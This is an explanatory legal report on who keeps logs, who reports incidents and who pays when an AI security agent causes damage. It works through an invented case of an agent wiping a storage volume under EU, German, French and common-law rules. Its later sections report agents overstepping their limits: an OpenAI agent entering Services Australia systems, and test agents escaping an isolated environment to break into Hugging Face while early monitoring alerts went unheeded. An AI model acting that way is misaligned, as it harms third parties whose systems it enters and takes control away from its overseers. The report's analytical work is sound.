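Sirkkavaara also wants records to reveal tampering through a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. However, a company that holds the whole log can rewrite an entry and recalculate everything after it, so his claim that the method avoids relying on a trusted third party is only partly true. The operator can close this gap by sending the client the latest fingerprint every hour.

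### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, starting on the same dates as its human oversight requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and let the provider and deployer monitor the system.

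Article 12 lists the required log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use and the people who verified a match. The article doesn't mention credentials, approvals or model versions. A high-risk agent would still need to log its model version, since a substantial modification is hard to identify without knowing what changed. A supporting standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was in preparation in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues.

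Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty.

So the party that has the logs must keep them, and the Act does not determine who that should be. If the agent runs as the developer's online service, the developer may hold the full record and the operator only a summary. If the operator runs the software itself, the duty falls mainly on the operator. A client that is not a deployer has no logging duty under Article 26, although its own servers record logins and commands. After an incident, three companies may each hold part of the story, and the client can't demand the other parts unless its contract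 provides for it. (A court may order disclosure, but only once there is a dispute.)

Six months is also too short a retention period for claims for damages, which a client can often bring years later. The operator and the client should agree to keep records of any action that changed something until such claims have expired. Logs of harmless read-only actions can be deleted sooner, particularly if they contain personal data.

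### Who must report, to whom and by when

| Law | Who reports | To whom | By when | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, after a serious incident | Market surveillance authority where it occurred, or in some cases the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
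| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system, after a serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk, after a serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
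| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential or important entity, after a significant incident | National incident response team or authority; affected customers where appropriate | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after that | Already, through national law |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Controller (whoever decides why and how to process the personal data), after a breach | Data protection authority, unless a risk is unlikely; the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours where feasible; the people affected without undue delay | May 2018 |
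| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor (whoever handles the data for a controller) | The controller | Without undue delay | May 2018 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer, after a severe security incident or if attackers exploit a vulnerability | National incident response team and ENISA; users | 24 hours, then 72; final report a month later, or 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability | 11 September 2026 |

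Most of these periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident. Under Article 73, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider's 15 days start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. A deployer that waits a week before telling the provider may use up nearly half of the provider's time. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

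Article 73 (first row) has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus, didn't postpone it because it is in Chapter IX of the Act, but did postpone the first three sections of Chapter III. Those sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system, so until they apply there is probably no system to report on. Under the Omnibus, the report goes to the AI Office instead of a national authority if the same company or group developed both the agent and its general-purpose model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure.

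The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, even indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

It is debatable whether wiping a volume harms "property", since the disk survives and only the data is lost. The Commission was due to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It announced a draft on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025), but no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

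The Act sets no fixed deadline in days for reporting incidents involving models with systemic risk. Developers that signed the Code of Practice have agreed to report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

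The GDPR deadline could still change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to extend it from 72 to 96 hours, to require reports to the authority only where the risk is high, and to create a single entry point for reports under several laws. This proposal is separate from the Omnibus adopted in July 2026, which did not change the GDPR, and it does not seem to have become law by early December. Companies should check whether it has before the agent goes into service.

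### The first 72 hours of the invented case

Suppose the agent isolates the 40 servers and wipes the volume shortly before 2:00 a.m. on a Tuesday in March 2027. NIS2 covers both companies, and both notice at 2:00.

| Hour | Operator | Client |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An analyst sees 40 isolations and switches the agent to read-only mode | Staff see servers go offline and phone the operator |
| 1 | Asks the developer to preserve its logs and not to update the agent | Revokes every credential that lets the agent change anything |
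| 2 | Copies the logs, instructions, settings and model version to storage that nobody can edit | Copies its login, server and storage logs, and stops all writing to the disk that held the volume |
| 4 | Compares the alarm with the client's backup schedule and finds no attacker | Confirms that the files went to its own backup storage and starts reconnecting servers |
| 8 | Checks whether the agent could make the same mistake at other clients | Lists whose data was on the volume and makes a first estimate of the loss |
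| 12 | Decides whether its own service had a significant incident | Decides the same, and tells customers what is offline or missing |
| 24 | Sends any early warning due under NIS2, and a first written account to the client | Sends its early warning under NIS2 |
| 48 | Passes on the developer's answer about the model version and known faults | Tries to restore the volume and assesses the risk to the people whose data is missing |
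| 72 | Sends its NIS2 notification if one is due | Sends its NIS2 notification and reports the data breach |

The last deadline expires at two o'clock on Friday morning, so in practice the reports have to be ready on Thursday afternoon.

The client almost certainly has to report the incident under NIS2. For cloud, data-centre and managed security companies, among others, a 2024 EU implementing regulation treats an incident as significant if it can cause the company a direct financial loss above 500,000 euros or 5 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The client's loss is 900,000 euros. The operator must apply the tests to itself, and whether it meets them is less clear. Sending an early warning is still the safer choice for the operator, because under NIS2 notifying an authority does not in itself increase a company's liability.

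An early warning has to indicate whether the client suspects a malicious act. At hour 1 the only explanation is the agent's alarm, which reports an attack. If nobody checks the alarm against the backup schedule, the client may repeat the agent's mistake to the authority and spend the next two days looking for an intruder.

Accidentally losing personal data is a breach under the GDPR even if no outsider saw it. The client is the controller for its own customer records. For data its business customers store, it is usually a processor and has to inform them so they can meet their own deadlines. Its role is less clear for the private customer's photographs, and it would be wise to include them in its report and tell the owner directly.

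Neither company has to report the incident under the AI Act, because the agent is not high-risk. If the agent counts as a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, the developer should take advice on whether it must report under that Act. No attacker exploited a vulnerability, but an incident can also be "severe" if it impairs a product's ability to protect important data.

### The Services Australia case

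These deadlines are of little use to a victim who doesn't know about the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed systems of Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits and runs the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August, notified the government on 10 September, and admitted it at a hearing in October.

OpenAI notified the agency at least 72 days after the access, and between 10 and 40 days after learning of it. For the first part of that delay, OpenAI had failed to detect the access. Better records, or someone reading them, might have shortened this part, but a reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware would not have. Once it knew, OpenAI still failed to notify the agency until September, so the agency had no notice from OpenAI on which to act, whether by checking what the agent had reached or by warning anyone affected.

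European law would have filled this gap only in part. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report a serious incident to the AI Office, but not to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered. NIS2 and the GDPR would require that organisation to report, but its deadlines can't start until it finds out. The developer and the organisation also have no contract that could require notice. An operator should therefore make it a fixed rule to tell the owner of any system its agent enters without permission within a day of discovering the entry, even if the investigation isn't complete.

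### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has faced the same problem in its role as a regulator. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 31 July, Commission officials said both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

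In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The Commission did not name the companies at the time (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). In October Henna Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

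More specific questions followed on Friday 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that AI companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If she is right, stricter deadlines will achieve little until the companies keep better records.

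The Commission has asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

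The companies may have a legal defence. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's text, exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that an agent that escaped from an internal test was still part of that test and therefore exempt. This argument is weak for a model already on sale. For an unreleased model, it would mean that a test could damage other people's systems and still not count as testing in real-world conditions. A court might nevertheless accept it, because the companies did not intend to test anything on those systems.

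Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. They say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

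## Working out who pays for the damage

After the incident in March, the client wants its 900,000 euros back and the owner of the photographs wants 1,500 euros. A contract is usually the easiest basis for a claim, because the claimant mainly has to show that the other party broke it. Without a contract, the claimant normally has to prove that someone was careless. A statute can also impose strict liability, but only for the kinds of damage it lists.

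Breaching the AI Act doesn't by itself give anyone a claim for damages. Authorities can impose fines and receive complaints, but they cannot award compensation. A breach can still help a claimant indirectly, for example as evidence of carelessness. In the invented case, the Act imposes almost no obligations because the agent is not high-risk.

### Claims under a contract

The owner's simplest claim is against the client, which agreed to store the photographs and no longer has them. Under the German Civil Code, a company that uses another firm to perform a contract is responsible for that firm's fault as if it were its own, so the client probably couldn't avoid paying by blaming the operator. The hosting terms may exclude liability for lost data, but EU consumer law prevents companies from relying on unfair standard terms against consumers.

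The client would claim from the operator, up to any cap in their contract. In Germany, once the client has shown a breach that caused its loss, the operator has to prove that it was not at fault. French law distinguishes between promising reasonable efforts and promising a result. If the operator promised only reasonable efforts, the client has to prove that the operator's efforts fell short. If the operator promised never to delete data without approval, proving that it did so is normally enough to show a breach. Most security work is a matter of effort, so a client under French law has good reason to ask the operator to promise a few specific results.

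### Claims based on fault

The client has no contract with the developer, and the owner has no contract with the operator or the developer. Their claims against these companies depend on national law, which differs considerably even between neighbouring countries.

#### Germany

Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or carelessly injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must pay for the damage. This list does not include money lost without any such injury, known as pure economic loss. German courts have treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk that held it. The client owns its disks, so it could probably claim the cost of the wiped volume and the income it lost as a result. It would have more trouble claiming for the 40 isolated servers, which were undamaged and only lacked a network connection. The owner of the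 photographs did not own the disk, and it is unsettled whether German law protects data as such.

The care a company owes depends on the danger it creates. A developer has to design and test the agent properly, give adequate instructions and watch for problems after the sale. If the agent was already faulty when the developer sold it, German courts make the developer prove that it was not careless. Businesses can rely on this rule as well as consumers, since it comes from a 1968 case brought by a farmer whose chickens were killed by a contaminated vaccine.

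An operator has to choose suitable permissions, supervise the agent and react to warnings. The six agencies' joint guidance would be useful evidence of what that involves, and an operator that let its agent wipe volumes without approval would struggle to explain why. An employer is also liable for damage its staff cause at work unless it proves that it chose and supervised them carefully. Some German lawyers would extend this rule to AI agents, but its wording covers only people.

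#### France

Article 1240 of the French Civil Code is much broader, because it covers any fault that causes damage to someone else. The owner of the photographs would not need to own the disk, and financial loss alone can be enough. Someone outside a contract can also rely on a breach of it as the fault. If the operator promised the client not to delete anything without approval and then did so, the owner could rely on that breach.

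In July 2024, the commercial chamber of France's highest court made this route less attractive. It ruled that an outsider who relies on somebody else's contract may also have to accept that contract's limits on liability, an exception to the usual rule that a cap binds only the parties. A cap of 240,000 euros would not affect a claim for 1,500 euros, but an exclusion for lost data might defeat it.

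French law also makes people strictly liable for harm caused by things in their custody, meaning things they use, direct and control. An operator does all three with its agent, at least in part. But the courts developed the rule for physical objects, and it is unsettled whether software counts as a "thing". Even if it does, the operator could argue that the developer had custody of the agent's inner workings. French courts have sometimes accepted this kind of argument about dangerous objects such as gas cylinders, where the user controlled the handling and the manufacturer controlled the construction.

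#### The client's own carelessness

A client also has a duty of care, mainly to itself, which includes steps such as keeping separate backups and issuing credentials that grant only limited access. Courts in both countries reduce a claim if the claimant's carelessness contributed to the damage, and German courts expect businesses to back up their data regularly.

Suppose the client kept its only copy of the volume where the agent could delete it, and a court holds the client 25 per cent responsible for the whole loss. The client's claim falls from 900,000 to 675,000 euros. If the operator's liability is capped at one million euros, the operator pays 225,000 euros less. If the cap is 240,000 euros, the client may recover the same amount despite its carelessness, because the reduced claim is still far above the cap.

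German law also reduces compensation if the claimant fails to limit the damage afterwards. French courts have generally not required victims to do this for the benefit of whoever caused the harm. A client that waits two weeks before calling a data recovery firm could therefore lose part of its claim in Germany but perhaps not in France.

#### Personal data

The owner of the photographs may have an easier claim under the GDPR, since pictures of recognisable people are personal data. Article 82 entitles a person to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, such as inadequate security. The controller or processor avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that a controller must prove its security was appropriate. The owner could rely on these rules against the client, and possibly against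 the operator if it processed the data for the client.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove when AI causes harm. According to a description reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the claimant then proved that the company had breached a duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did.

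The proposal would have helped companies as well as private individuals. But the Commission saw no prospect of agreement between the lawmakers and withdrew it in 2025, so claimants still depend on national law, such as the German rule from 1968. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this has left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

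Italy has filled some of these gaps. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence and a presumption of causation that the defendant can disprove. Claimants can also sue the liability insurer directly, which helps if the operator is too small to pay 900,000 euros. An Italian client may therefore have a better claim than a German or French one, even though the EU wanted common rules.

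### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is a strict liability law that covers AI agents. It replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind. The claimant must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

#### Who can claim, and for what

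Only natural persons have a right to compensation, so the client cannot claim its 900,000 euros under the directive, however badly the agent behaved. The directive covers only these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes

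The family photographs fall under the last heading. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive and includes the cost of restoring them, so the owner can claim the 1,500 euros. If the client had restored the photographs from a backup for free, there would have been no loss to compensate. Oddly, the owner might also receive less if nobody could restore them, because there would be no restoration bill, and any compensation for sentimental value depends on national law.

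The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. Property is excluded only if its use is exclusively professional, while any professional use excludes data, according to the preamble. If the owner were a wedding photographer who also used the pictures to advertise, the claim for the data would therefore fail. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) applies the property test to data instead.

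The directive doesn't cover pure economic loss either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not for money the agent loses. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) concludes that the regime largely excludes online software sold purely to businesses. This is true of business customers' losses, but the developer of a business tool can still owe money to private individuals whose data the tool destroys.

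The client can benefit from the directive indirectly by compensating its private customers, taking over their claims and bringing them against the developer. A single claim for 1,500 euros would not be worth pursuing, but a hosting company might have thousands of them. Consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of many people.

#### Which products the new rules cover

The directive applies to products "placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026". The original text gave 9 December, which left a gap for products first sold that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026, but many law firms still quote the old one.

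Placing on the market means supplying a product in the EU for the first time. For physical goods, this normally refers to each item, but an agent that runs as an online service may have no individual copies. If the developer has offered the same agent since 2025, it could argue that the 1985 directive still applies. The owner would then probably get nothing for deleted data. The owner could reply that the operator only received the agent in January 2027. A substantial modification, including one made through an update, also brings an older product under the new rules. Replacing the underlying model might count as one if it changed the risk. The rest of this account assumes that the new directive applies.

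#### Product and manufacturer

Software is a product whether it runs on a customer's own machine or in the cloud, and the European Union treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Services as such are also outside the directive, so it covers the agent used in the operator's monitoring service but not the service itself.

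In the invented case, the developer is therefore the manufacturer. If a defective model made the agent defective, the model developer is also liable, as the manufacturer of a component, and the owner can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable as well.

The operator can become a manufacturer by building the agent itself, putting its own name on it, or substantially modifying it and then supplying it or putting it into service. Under the AI Act, rebranding transfers the provider's duties only if the agent is high-risk, but the Product Liability Directive has no such condition. An operator that sells an agent under its own brand may therefore have few duties under the AI Act, because the agent is not high-risk, and still be strictly liable for damage the agent causes.

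#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts have to consider its foreseeable use, its ability to learn and its interaction with other products. For a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, they also consider whether it failed to do so.

The owner would argue that a security agent exists to protect data and should not destroy it because of an ordinary backup. The developer would reply that every detection system raises false alarms, and that the operator allowed the agent to wipe volumes without approval. The owner's argument seems better if the agent came with that permission switched on. If the developer's instructions required approval and the operator turned that requirement off, a court could find that the agent was safe enough as sold, unless the developer should have foreseen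 that operators would do this.

A warning in the manual is not enough to make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm this behaviour causes. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by saying nobody could have predicted what its agent would do.

#### Updates and continuing control

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or connected services within the manufacturer's control, or from missing safety updates. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it.

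If a developer sells a sound agent in January and sends out an update in February that makes it mistake backups for attacks, the developer is liable as if the agent had been defective from the start. The German government's reason, reported in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), is that manufacturers that can still change a product after selling it can also still prevent its defects. But if the developer supplied a correction and the software's owner didn't install it, the missing update is no longer within the developer's control.

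#### Evidence and presumptions

The owner of the photographs has no access to the agent's logs. If the owner presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within proportionate limits and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present this evidence in an understandable form. However, the directive gives the owner access only to the defendant's evidence, so an owner who sues the developer can't get the operator's logs unless national law allows it.

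The owner can also rely on several presumptions, all of which the developer may rebut.

| What the owner shows | What the court presumes | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | The agent was defective | Depends on how the developer behaves in court |
| The agent breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | The agent was defective | Little help, because the AI Act's high-risk rules and the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties don't yet apply |
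| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The agent was defective | Arguable, because wiping a backup looks like a malfunction but the agent executed its commands correctly |
| The agent was defective, and such defects typically cause such damage | The defect caused the damage | Likely to help once the owner has established a defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Probably the owner's best chance |

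The owner can use the last presumption without having to explain how the AI system works or why it makes proof difficult. The European Union chose this standard to help claimants while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". According to Mondaq, Sweden nevertheless reads the presumptions as a reversal in practice. The difference matters for small claims, which rarely justify the cost of expert evidence.

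#### Defences and time limits

The developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under its control, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available anywhere. Showing that the developer itself did not know how to find the defect is not enough. Backups and data theft involve similar copying, so a developer would find it hard to claim that nobody could have discovered the problem.

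Carelessness by the operator or client does not reduce what the developer owes the owner. A court can reduce the amount if the owner was careless, though it may not expect a private customer who pays for storage to keep a second copy. Contract terms cannot limit the developer's liability to the owner. After paying the owner, the developer can try to recover some of the money from any other company liable for the same damage, such as the model developer.

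A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

### Which countries have adopted the new rules

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to Mondaq, only Hungary had done so by June, and ten others had published drafts. Hausding (2026) announced in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the German parliament would vote on 8 October. The Bundestag passed the law, which applies from 9 December, according to the news article *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

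Other countries are behind. On 28 October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as still at an early stage. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

A claimant can lose the case if a country is late in passing a law to implement the directive. A directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, so without that law the owner of the photographs could not sue the developer under the directive alone. A court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it can't allow a claim that contradicts the national statute. The owner might then have to seek compensation from the state for its delay, which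 would take a lot of work to recover 1,500 euros.

The directive generally forbids countries to give claimants more or less protection than it does, but some differences will remain. Finland's draft excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany and Sweden wanted to keep it. Germany has also added a source of evidence by requiring market surveillance authorities to disclose relevant information, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a press release from the Social Democrats (SPD) in the Bundestag.

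At an expert hearing reported in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the German consumer federation's representative called for a right to evidence before a lawsuit starts. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, saw little need for it because he expects manufacturers to hand over evidence voluntarily if it shows that a lawsuit would fail. That is plausible, but a claimant with a good case may still have to sue to find out what the evidence shows.

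### How common-law systems attribute a program's acts

The United States, Canada and England have common-law systems, in which much of the law comes from court decisions. Courts there start by treating a program as a tool of the person who uses it.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized American agency law in its 2006 Restatement (Third) of Agency. Under the Restatement, a program can be neither an agent nor a principal. If it malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other malfunctioning instrument. Courts often follow the Restatement but don't have to. The rule identifies the user as the party to sue, but it doesn't decide the case because it leaves open whether the user was careless.

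American statutes on electronic contracts use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. These statutes help a cloud company argue that it has a valid contract when an operator's agent orders 200 servers by mistake, but they don't determine who pays when an agent wipes a storage volume.

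#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his journey. This was wrong, and the airline refused the refund. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate.

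This is a final decision on the merits, but it came from a small-claims tribunal and no other court has to follow it. It also concerned false information on a company's own website, not an agent working on someone else's systems. The reasoning about the chatbot would still apply to an operator, because an agent that deletes data is not a separate person either.

#### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday itself, alleging that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed much of the case to continue because employers had arguably delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make it their "agent" under anti-discrimination law. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants over forty to join the age claim.

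Both rulings came before any trial, and neither found that Workday had discriminated. The "agent" in this case is Workday itself, not its software. The ruling matters to operators because it suggests that a supplier to which a client delegates part of its work may be directly liable to the people affected, at least where a statute extends liability to agents. Applying this to a wiped volume would be hard to justify, because no comparable statute exists for that kind of damage.

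#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. It allowed her to treat the app as a product in her claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. It also let her continue with a claim against Google as the supplier of a component.

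At that stage a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the court did not decide whether the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the reasoning, though other judges may find it persuasive. The reasoning would help a person injured by an agent more than a company that loses money, because American product liability law generally does not cover pure economic loss.

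#### England

English law imposes strict liability for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but Parliament wrote the Act for tangible goods. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce therefore also examined the law of negligence. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* summarises the Taskforce's draft statement, which deals with economic harm mainly through professional negligence and false statements. A security firm that uses an agent carelessly might be liable for professional negligence, although its client would normally sue under the contract.

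On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, the official law reform body, proposed bringing English product liability law closer to the new EU rules. *Product liability* provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products and compensating people for destroyed data. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases in which evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow late in 2027. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate, so an English owner of photographs could not rely on these proposals in March 2027.

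### Proposals for reform

The Product Liability Directive gives companies, including the client, no strict liability claim. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president are split over bringing back AI liability rules. The main options are to make operators strictly liable, make developers strictly liable, or keep fault-based liability but require companies to prove that they were careful.

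Supporters of strict liability for operators argue that operators decide where an agent works and what it may do. Operators can also monitor the agent and buy insurance, and a victim can find them more easily than the developer of a model several contracts away. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for such a rule for high-risk AI, with compensation limited to two million euros for death or injury and one million for property damage. The main objection is that operators would pay for mistakes in models they can't inspect or repair, and could recover little from a developer with a low liability cap.

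Developers are better placed to repair the agent. One correction protects every customer, and the developer can spread the cost of compensation across all of them through its price. However, the harm an agent can do depends on credentials that the developer doesn't choose. This weakens a comparison made by a Green member of the European Parliament, quoted by Stanciuc, between AI and a phone charger that explodes at home ("we never call it innovative"), because a charger does much the same thing in every house. If the developer always paid, operators would also have less reason to restrict what the agent can do.

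A reversed burden of proof would leave careful companies free of liability. It would put the burden on the party that has the logs, and a company that kept none would usually lose. The GDPR and the German rule from 1968 already work roughly this way, so courts have experience with it. The main objection is that if everyone was careful and the agent caused harm anyway, the victim would get nothing. Companies might also concentrate on producing documents that look good in court.

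Strict liability for the operator seems the best of these options for people outside the contracts. The owner of the photographs could not choose the agent, limit its access or negotiate a price for the risk, and 1,500 euros is too little to fund a dispute about who was careful. The client probably needs only a reversed burden of proof, because it chose the operator and could negotiate the cap and keep its own backups. The operator would still have difficulty recovering money from the developer. Lawmakers could reduce this difficulty by restricting liability caps when the agent itself was defective, but this would make agents more expensive.

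None of these rules helps if the liable company is insolvent. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to use compensation schemes for that situation, preferably without public money. At the Bundestag hearing, the consumer federation suggested creating a fund if future cases show a need for one. It would be modelled on the fund that protects German package travellers when a tour operator fails. Companies that sell or run agents would presumably pay into it, including those whose agents never cause damage.

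## When the agent enters a third party's systems

An agent can also harm an organisation that never agreed to let it in. The organisation issued no credentials, had no say in the approval rules and may not know that the agent exists. Several break-ins of this kind, made public in 2026, happened while AI developers were having new models tested rather than during work for a client. But an operator whose agent strays beyond a client's network would face much the same legal questions.

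### The break-ins of 2026

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out of their isolated test environment, and a research model that it never meant to release was mainly responsible. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports.

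OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and configured the test. It left out some of the safeguards that its commercial products have, to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". It therefore accepts that its precautions failed, but it does not accept that anyone at the company wanted the break-in.

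Much of the legal argument depends on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. The company's technical report (OpenAI, August 2026) gives these dates:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it was not supposed to.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
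- 5 July: staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal server. They traced this to agents, took the server offline and began closing the weaknesses they had found.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed the tests.
- 11 to 13 July: agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

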